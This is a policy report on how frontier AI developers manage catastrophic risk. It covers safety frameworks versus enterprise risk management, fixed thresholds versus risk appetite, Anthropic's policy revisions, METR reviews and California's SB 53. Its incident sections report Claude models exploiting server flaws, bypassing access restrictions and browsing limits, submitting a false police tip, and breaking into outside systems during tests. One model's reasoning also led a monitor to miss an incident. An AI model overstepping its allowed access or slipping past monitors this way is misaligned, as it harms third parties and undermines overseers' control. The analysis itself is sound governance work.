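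SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third in the study. Campos is an author of both this assessment and the comparison with standards, so the two are not fully independent. But the researchers published their reasoning and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can check them.

The scores are also becoming outdated. In a revised version of the study, a company that copied all its peers' best practices would score 51% overall. This version mentions Anthropic's new policy from February 2026 but still scores the one from May 2025. Anthropic got only 25% for board oversight, partly because it had no designated risk committee. It now has a safety and risk committee, so that score is probably too low. But the new policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, which would presumably lower its score elsewhere.

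#### Whether the standards fit

Defenders of separate frameworks can reply that the scores reflect the test as much as the companies, since AI developers don't have the decades of accidents that aviation engineers learned from. None of the twelve companies in the study expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. This could be because they were all careless or because nobody knows how to do it credibly.

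In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that plans to verify and audit safety claims are getting ahead of the science. She sees no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass those tests. An internal auditor who applied a standard checklist to this problem could give the board unwarranted confidence.

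The study's figures help separate the two explanations. In risk analysis, a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would still score only 28%, because hardly anyone in the industry has a good method, so the poor fit is a plausible excuse there. In governance, the same company would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so good practice exists and most companies hadn't written it into their frameworks.

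A developer doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer, give a safety team a budget or have someone check that the tests took place. The concern about isolated safety frameworks is mostly about governance, so the reply that corporate risk management fits catastrophic AI risk poorly does little to answer it. That reply is a better defence of how the frameworks assess risk, and a good reason not to replace their specialised tests with a generic scoring grid.

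### Unintended actions by Anthropic's models

Documents can't establish whether safety work is isolated in practice, so it helps to look at incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes what Claude models did on real websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around its browsing tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

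The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they still criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

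Siloing doesn't seem to explain most of the delay, because it would require someone at Anthropic to have known about the tip without telling the people who could act. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), published by the news site Novaknown, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. If that date is right, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew. The remaining nine days might reflect slow communication between departments or the time it took to investigate, but there is no public evidence either way.

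Poor monitoring therefore better explains the delay, but the tip itself had other causes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or send destructive material, but hadn't forbidden it to fill in forms. Anthropic also blames most of the incidents on what it calls persistence, Claude's tendency to work around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given.

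A corporate risk register might not have caught this either, because a false tip in a spam folder would rank near the bottom of any list scored by severity. A framework for catastrophes doesn't cover that kind of harm either. A company could miss such an incident because it is too small for both processes, even though it reveals a weakness in monitoring that might matter a great deal with a more capable model.

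#### The earlier cybersecurity incidents

Integration would probably have helped more with four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

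Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it thought might have been online, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and then found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic seems to have lacked a reliable record of which tests could reach the internet, which is an ordinary operational problem. A company that managed safety tests like its other operations would list every test with internet access, give each an owner and set a deadline for reading the logs. It would also check an outside supplier's work before relying on it. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's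 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company also has software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release to reveal danger, but the tests were also a source of it. A safety team that sees itself as the company's protection might not think to put its own tests in the risk register. An enterprise risk officer could add them without understanding much about AI.

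But ERM couldn't have fixed the models; that is a job for alignment researchers. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, deciding that the real internet was a simulation, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks hadn't shown how serious the problem was. In a recreation of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

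What happened after the incidents is also some evidence that safety work was not isolated from company decisions. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their model training to improve safety. Training is central to their business, so in these cases evidence from safety work did change an important decision, though only after real incidents had become public.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Report

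Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

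Cotra's point about immature science explains this much better than siloing does. No one has a dependable way to rule out misalignment, so the missing knowledge isn't in the finance department or anywhere else in the company.

Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The cause could be a shortage of engineers or computing power, which could in turn come from siloing. The cause could equally be technical difficulty. For instance, one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

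The review suggests one practical use for integration. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the case for low risk will stop holding as they improve, and the people planning the next models have the best idea of when that will happen. Suppose the product team expects a much stronger model in nine months and better monitoring takes a year to build. A safety team that knows the product plan, rather than first seeing the model a month before release, can ask for the monitoring budget now or warn the board that the launch will have to wait.

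METR's other reviews concern the risk that AI might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous Risk Report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Specialists can disagree about such a question even when their team is well connected to the rest of the company.

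### Protecting safety staff from commercial pressure

Separation can also be useful. If the manager of the team that had three days for its biological tests reports to an executive responsible for the launch, the manager may learn to stop asking for two weeks. The company's process would then be fully integrated, but nobody would raise objections, and the risk register would look reassuring. A safety team with its own budget and direct access to the board could refuse to approve the launch.

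This problem is familiar in ordinary risk management. Risk standards distinguish the executives who manage risk from the bodies that oversee them, much as the three lines model does. Stelling and colleagues explain that other dangerous industries separate the people who assess risks from those who make decisions, so that commercial pressure doesn't override safety. Bringing safety work into ERM therefore shouldn't mean putting it under the head of product.

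AI companies have only partly arranged this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90%, the highest of any advisory committee in the study, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw whether the company followed its policy, so it was unclear whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. The version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored did send complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

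Independent reviewers often have less information, as METR's reviews illustrate. Jurkovic and colleagues worked outside Anthropic, but they had only the company's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers report that their conclusions didn't change. For the November review, however, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

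A developer could offer its own safety staff similar terms. The staff would see the budget, the product plan and the promises to customers, as integration requires. They would also have the right to send the board objections that the executives responsible for the launch can't edit.

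## Risk appetite and fixed safety thresholds

When a safety team's objection reaches the board, the directors need a rule for deciding how to respond. The model may be ready and customers may be waiting, but the safeguards may be weaker than planned. If the directors apply the company's risk appetite, a larger expected gain can justify a larger risk. Under a fixed safety threshold, the company has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back, regardless of the expected gain.

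Economists distinguish trade-offs, which weigh gains against risks, from constraints, which are limits that apply no matter how large the gain. A company can use either one inside or outside ERM.

### One release under two rules

Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects a new model to earn $5 billion a year. The company has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that the model helps cause a mass-casualty event. It estimates the chance without safeguards at 1 in 2,000, so the safeguards have to cut the risk fivefold, but they cut it only threefold, to 1 in 6,000.

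The company has to stop if it follows the threshold, but goes ahead if it follows a risk appetite based on its own losses. Even if the event would destroy the company, the expected loss is $500 billion divided by 6,000, or about $83 million a year, which is far less than a $5 billion profit.

| | No safeguards | Present safeguards | Safeguards that meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
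| Expected firm loss, at most | $250 million | $83 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm to society, if the event does $10 trillion of damage | $5 billion | $1.7 billion | $1 billion |
| Decision by firm loss | Go | Go | Go |
| Decision by threshold | Stop | Stop | Go |

A company that considered only its own losses would release this model with no safeguards. It would hold back only if the chance of disaster rose above 1% a year, because 1% of $500 billion is $5 billion. A 1% chance is a hundred times the fixed limit. If the expected profit doubled, the company would accept 2%.

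Better safeguards are also worth very different amounts to a company under the two rules. Cutting the risk from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the expected firm loss by $33 million a year, so a company that followed its risk appetite would spend no more than that. Under the threshold, the same improvement would let the company earn $5 billion. A fixed limit can therefore give even a purely profit-seeking company a strong reason to invest in safety, if its managers expect the limit to hold.

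The two rules would still give different results if the company counted public harm in full. With the present safeguards, the expected harm to society is $1.7 billion a year, well below the profit. The threshold is therefore stricter here than a cost-benefit calculation that includes all public harm, so its supporters need an argument other than dilution. They can point out that the people who would die don't receive the profit. They can also argue that the estimates may be badly wrong, and that leaders who want to launch will tend to believe the ones that favor launching.

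A fixed limit can also waste money. The company might spend $3 billion a year on safeguards that prevent less than $1 billion of expected harm, because it would still keep $2 billion of profit. Many industries deal with this by combining a limit with a trade-off between cost and risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

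### Limits on harm and limits on ability

The 1-in-10,000 limit is a risk threshold, because it restricts the likelihood and severity of harm itself. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. In a GovAI paper, Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold.

The company first chooses a risk threshold, then uses a threat model to find the capability level at which an AI model would exceed it. In the example, suppose experts think there is a 5% chance each year that some group seriously attempts a biological attack, and that the AI model would raise the group's chance of success by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. To stay within the threshold of 1 in 10,000 without safeguards, the AI model could raise the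 chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points. The company would set its capability threshold at the test result that experts associate with that increase.

Capability thresholds make daily decisions easier, since a laboratory can measure what a model does on a biology test much more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of an epidemic. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. If the chance of a serious attempt doubled from 5% to 10%, a model exactly at the threshold would carry twice the permitted risk with the same test score. Koessler and colleagues found that companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can also make a threshold too strict.

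#### Why they leave out risks to the company

Koessler and colleagues exclude financial, legal and reputational risks to the developer. They present this as a matter of scope, but their main argument for risk thresholds is also a reason for it. A risk threshold applies directly to externalities, meaning harm to people outside the company, so it can help align the company's conduct with what society cares about in a way that a limit on the company's own losses couldn't.

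They add that a common measure, such as expected deaths, would help a company divide its safety budget consistently between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to look at a risk estimate and decide that it was acceptable all along.

Their recommendation is more cautious than the strict rule in the example. They want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. As long as risk estimates are unreliable, they think a risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it. Crossing one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They exclude the company's own losses from the measurement of societal risk, but they expect its appetite for business risk and its rivals' release plans to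 influence the final decision.

#### Choosing the number

Whoever sets a fixed limit still has to weigh the technology's benefits against its risks. They do this once, before anyone knows how much a particular launch would earn. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

Regulators in other industries have set very different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators of dangerous goods transport treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss regulators of fixed installations and tunnels treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. By those standards, the limit in the example is lenient.

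The limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. AI companies likewise have to decide whether a limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten developers each used up a separate yearly allowance of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

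### From a public limit to paired indicators

A board can't tell by looking at a model whether it meets a risk limit of "1 in 10,000". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to turn such a limit into things that staff can measure. SaferAI later derived its 65 scoring criteria from this method.

The process has five steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. Regulators should ideally do this. Until they do, a developer should state its own tolerance and consult the public.
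2. Model how the harm could happen, and have experts estimate the probability of each step.
3. Choose a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and set a threshold for it.
4. Choose a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, and set the level they must reach once the danger passes its threshold.
5. Keep measuring both, and put development on hold if the safeguards can't reach the required level.

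In the running example, the risk indicator is the biology score at which experts expect the model to raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. The control indicator is the share of dangerous attempts that the safeguards stop. To cut the risk fivefold, they have to stop 80%. Expert testers find that they stop about 67%, so the company has to wait. (This assumes that real attackers would do about as well as the testers.)

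Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. The safeguards would have to stop 90% of attempts if society halved the tolerance to 1 in 20,000, or if the tolerance stayed the same and a better model raised the attacker's chance by two points. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they often have to limit the model's abilities instead.

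#### What the method takes from ERM

Much of what Campos and colleagues propose is ordinary corporate risk management. They want each risk to have an owner, with a separate chief risk officer to challenge the owners. They note that most industries call the team supporting that officer enterprise risk management. They also propose a risk register that records both indicators alongside the usual entries.

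But the limit at the top of the chain is society's tolerance. In this register, the example model would appear as a breach even though the company expects to lose only $83 million. The method therefore fits the linked arrangement well.

A fixed risk tolerance still leaves room for commercial priorities. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that makes most of its money from coding tools might allow more risk from cyberattacks and less from biology, but profit would not influence the total risk it takes.

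The arithmetic makes the method look more exact than it is. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the developer responds with a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in damage below 1%. They acknowledge that it is still difficult to link test scores and security levels to an amount of risk in this way. A developer can also apply the method as easily with a lax tolerance as with a strict one. One of their illustrations allows up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which many people would consider far too high.

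### Uncertain estimates

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a serious attempt, and under a fixed limit a small change in that guess can reverse the decision on whether to release the model. If the chance were 2% instead of 5%, the present safeguards would bring the risk down to 1 in 15,000 and the company could release the model. At 10%, the risk would be 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit.

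The firm-loss rule produces a steadier result only because that result barely depends on the size of the danger. Even if someone were certain to attempt an attack every year, the company's expected loss with the present safeguards would be about $1.7 billion, and the company would still go ahead. Uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise limit, but replacing the limit with risk appetite is a poor way to deal with it.

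Capability thresholds are easier to check, though not as easy as their designers hoped. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

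In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so it acted as though the model had and activated ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes software to block dangerous requests about weapons. A company can always handle uncertainty this way, by requiring proof that a model is below the threshold instead of proof that it is above, but it will sometimes pay for safeguards it didn't need. Anthropic considered the cost of ASL-3 reasonable but feared that the cost of later levels might not be.

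Applying a numerical limit would be harder still. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". To compare that with a limit of 1 in 10,000, a board would need someone to turn the phrase into a number, and two careful experts might differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Pressure to understate a model's abilities

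A strict threshold makes certain findings very expensive. In the example, a finding that the safeguards stop 67% of attempts costs the company $5 billion a year, while a finding of 80% costs it nothing. This incentive can affect the results even if nobody lies, because staff can choose an easier test, stop testing early, or give the model the benefit of the doubt.

Under the old version of Anthropic's policy, crossing a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for changing the policy.

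Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 left a lot of room for judgement. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy page that the model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. There is no evidence that anyone understated the model's abilities, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company made such a close decision sincerely or because it was convenient.

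Evaluators face less pressure under a risk appetite than under a fixed threshold, because leaders can admit that a model is dangerous and release it anyway. A board may therefore have to choose between a candid risk estimate that has little effect on the release decision and an influential one that people have reason to distort. Koessler and colleagues suggest reducing the distortion by, for example, bringing in outside assessors and dividing the question among experts. One expert might estimate how much a model helps with planning a biological attack, another with obtaining the agent, and a third with releasing it, so that none of them would know whether the combined figure was above the limit.

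### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It abandoned that commitment on February 24, 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not restore it.

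| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for going ahead | Safeguards must keep risk at an acceptable level | A Risk Report explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required of Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry, with more modest plans for Anthropic |
| If a rival goes ahead without equal safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own and press the US government to act | Anthropic can take the rival's risk into account, with extra disclosure and sometimes extra approval |
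| Pausing | Implied if safeguards fall short | Promised only under certain conditions involving rivals, otherwise optional |

Anthropic's old commitment was never absolute. GovAI notes that the first version, from 2023, already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and that the second version widened this exception. In 2026, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but gave up the general promise that its own future models would stay below an acceptable level of risk.

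In this report's terms, Anthropic replaced a constraint with a trade-off between risks and benefits to the world, which is very different from weighing profit against the firm's own losses. The company in the earlier example could go ahead under such a policy if it argued that the model's benefits to the public outweighed the expected harm of $1.7 billion a year.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

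Anthropic gave three further reasons in the February announcement. Capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the standards for these safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

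These reasons are serious because a promise that a company can't keep does little for safety, and the public faces the combined risk from every developer. However, the argument about falling behind also matches Anthropic's commercial interest. When the company defends a risky decision by comparing itself with rivals, it may count advancing the most capable models and contributing to safety research among the benefits. A commercial lead can then be counted as a benefit to the public. It may be one, but the company has a commercial incentive to believe so.

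#### The critics

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, though he prefers an open change to a quiet one on the eve of a release. He expects the company to use its rivals' behaviour as a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its promise.

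When Evan Hubinger defended the policy in 2023, he insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the revision, he said he had only described where the lines were, not promised that they would never move. This is a fair description of the text, but it concedes the critics' main point that a clear threshold isn't firm if the company can replace it.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without matching Anthropic's new disclosures. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment nobody will follow.

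#### Whether the old thresholds worked

The evidence on whether fixed safety thresholds change company behaviour is mixed. Anthropic says its old safety policy led it to build better software for blocking dangerous requests, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. So the threshold changed the company's behaviour when compliance was difficult but feasible.

Anthropic also adjusted its requirements repeatedly. In October 2024 it changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into only a checkpoint for more testing. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. In July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated AI research doesn't apply if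 AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays constant or slows.

Each change may have been sensible on its own. Together with the February revision, the changes suggest that a voluntary threshold constrains a company only while its leaders find the burden of obeying it tolerable. After that, it works much like risk appetite, because leaders weigh the burden of the safeguards against the drawbacks of changing the rule.

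The procedure for changing a threshold therefore matters as much as the threshold itself. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change a threshold without advance notice. It could make its thresholds firmer by requiring several months' notice, or by applying a looser threshold only to models it hasn't yet begun to train.

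In place of binding requirements for the future, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals have had some effect. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. The goal had been to match or exceed everything that participants in its public bug bounty could find. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose these goals partly because it could achieve them, so meeting them doesn't show what it would do if safety required something much more expensive.

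### The argument that rivals pose the risk anyway

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each company's safeguards leave a 1-in-6,000 chance of disaster. An attacker needs only one of the models, so if one is already on sale, releasing the other might add only 1 in 60,000 to the risk. That is within a limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk. Each company can make this argument about the other's model, so both pass the test while the public faces a total risk of more than 1 in 6,000.

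Koessler and colleagues (2024) think it usually makes sense to measure how much a model adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they warn that if companies include the expected behaviour of competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis." If the company concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high in absolute terms and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, its Risk Report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval, but only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision.

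GovAI's summary overstates the rule by describing approval as necessary whenever the decision rests partly on the comparison. In Anthropic's text, a partial role requires only the additional disclosure. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. By contrast, a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges it to be.

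An important strength of the rule is that Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, so it can't use the comparison to hide the total risk. In the example, each company would have to disclose the 1 in 6,000 as well as the 1 in 60,000. Readers could then see that the limit had failed, although neither company would have to stop.

Anthropic has also promised to delay its models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model (one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research), it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. These promises restore a constraint where the argument about falling behind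 is weakest. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either promise applies. Neither applies when several companies are close together and some are careless, which may be the most dangerous case.

### A pause without a binding threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay.

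The pause is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would always find a reason to continue. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to say whether this pause will qualify. Halting general release also doesn't stop a developer from using a model internally, where Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned models to appear first.

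Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A voluntary pause depends on their willingness to begin and continue it. The company in the earlier example would know that it had to raise the share of attacks its safeguards stop from 67% to 80% before releasing its model. But unless one of Anthropic's promises about competitors applies, its leaders can decide for themselves when they have done enough.

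## What the law requires of developers and their boards

Anthropic's leaders can decide when to end a voluntary pause, but the law gives developers less freedom over what they disclose and report. California has regulated the largest AI developers since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. The European Union's requirements for developers took effect in August 2025. Corporate law separately governs what directors must monitor and whose interests they may consider.

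A law can require a company to publish a separate document without requiring it to run a separate process. Suppose a developer's enterprise risk officer assesses catastrophic risks, its internal auditors check the safeguards, and its ordinary risk committee oversees both. The developer could satisfy such a law by describing this work in a safety framework and publishing it on its website.

### California's SB 53

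California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, contains the definition on which everything else depends. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

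- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act also provides that "loss of value of equity does not count" as property damage. Suppose a model acting on its own attacks a hospital network, injures 20 people, destroys $300 million of equipment and reduces its developer's market value by $200 billion. That incident would be below both limits. If the attack seriously injured 60 people, it would be above one of them, even if the developer's market value didn't change. A developer therefore can't use its expected fall in value to decide which risks are catastrophic under SB 53.

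The exclusion doesn't cover all of a developer's own losses. If a model escaped control and destroyed more than $1 billion worth of its developer's data centres, the damage would still count, because the Act includes property regardless of who owns it.

California's thresholds are also far lower than the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung use, so the cap on what owners can lose is irrelevant to the smaller events in this category.

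#### The framework and who is responsible for it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for model weights and incident response.

The Act requires a company to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It doesn't require a risk officer, a board committee or a safety budget. A company could assign responsibility for the processes to its chief financial officer or to a safety team that has no contact with finance.

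The law is more specific about internal use. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively inside its own business, and the danger that the model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These duties don't depend on public release, so they would still apply to a developer that had paused it.

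The Act involves directors through its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A safety manager given three days for a two-week test could use this channel if she believed in good faith that the shortcut created a substantial danger to the public. The directors would then know about it, but the Act doesn't require them to give her more time.

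#### Penalties and gaps

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The company in the earlier example expected its new model to earn $5 billion a year, or $1 million in less than two hours. A single penalty would give the company little reason to delay the launch, though a public lawsuit could cost it much more.

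Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework and can be fined for failing to follow it. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a firm promise creates legal exposure that "we may consider" does not. The company can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements limits how far the company's published account can differ from its practice, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

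The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its framework. The text of California's SB 53 supports this, since the state receives summaries, incident reports and complaints but doesn't require an audit.

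SB 53's incident reporting rules also have a gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the Act didn't apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests would probably fall outside the definition too. Such incidents can be the best warning a board gets, so a board told only about the incidents that SB 53 requires the company to report would be badly informed.

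### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, and its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such prohibition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the replacement closely tracks California's law in many respects.

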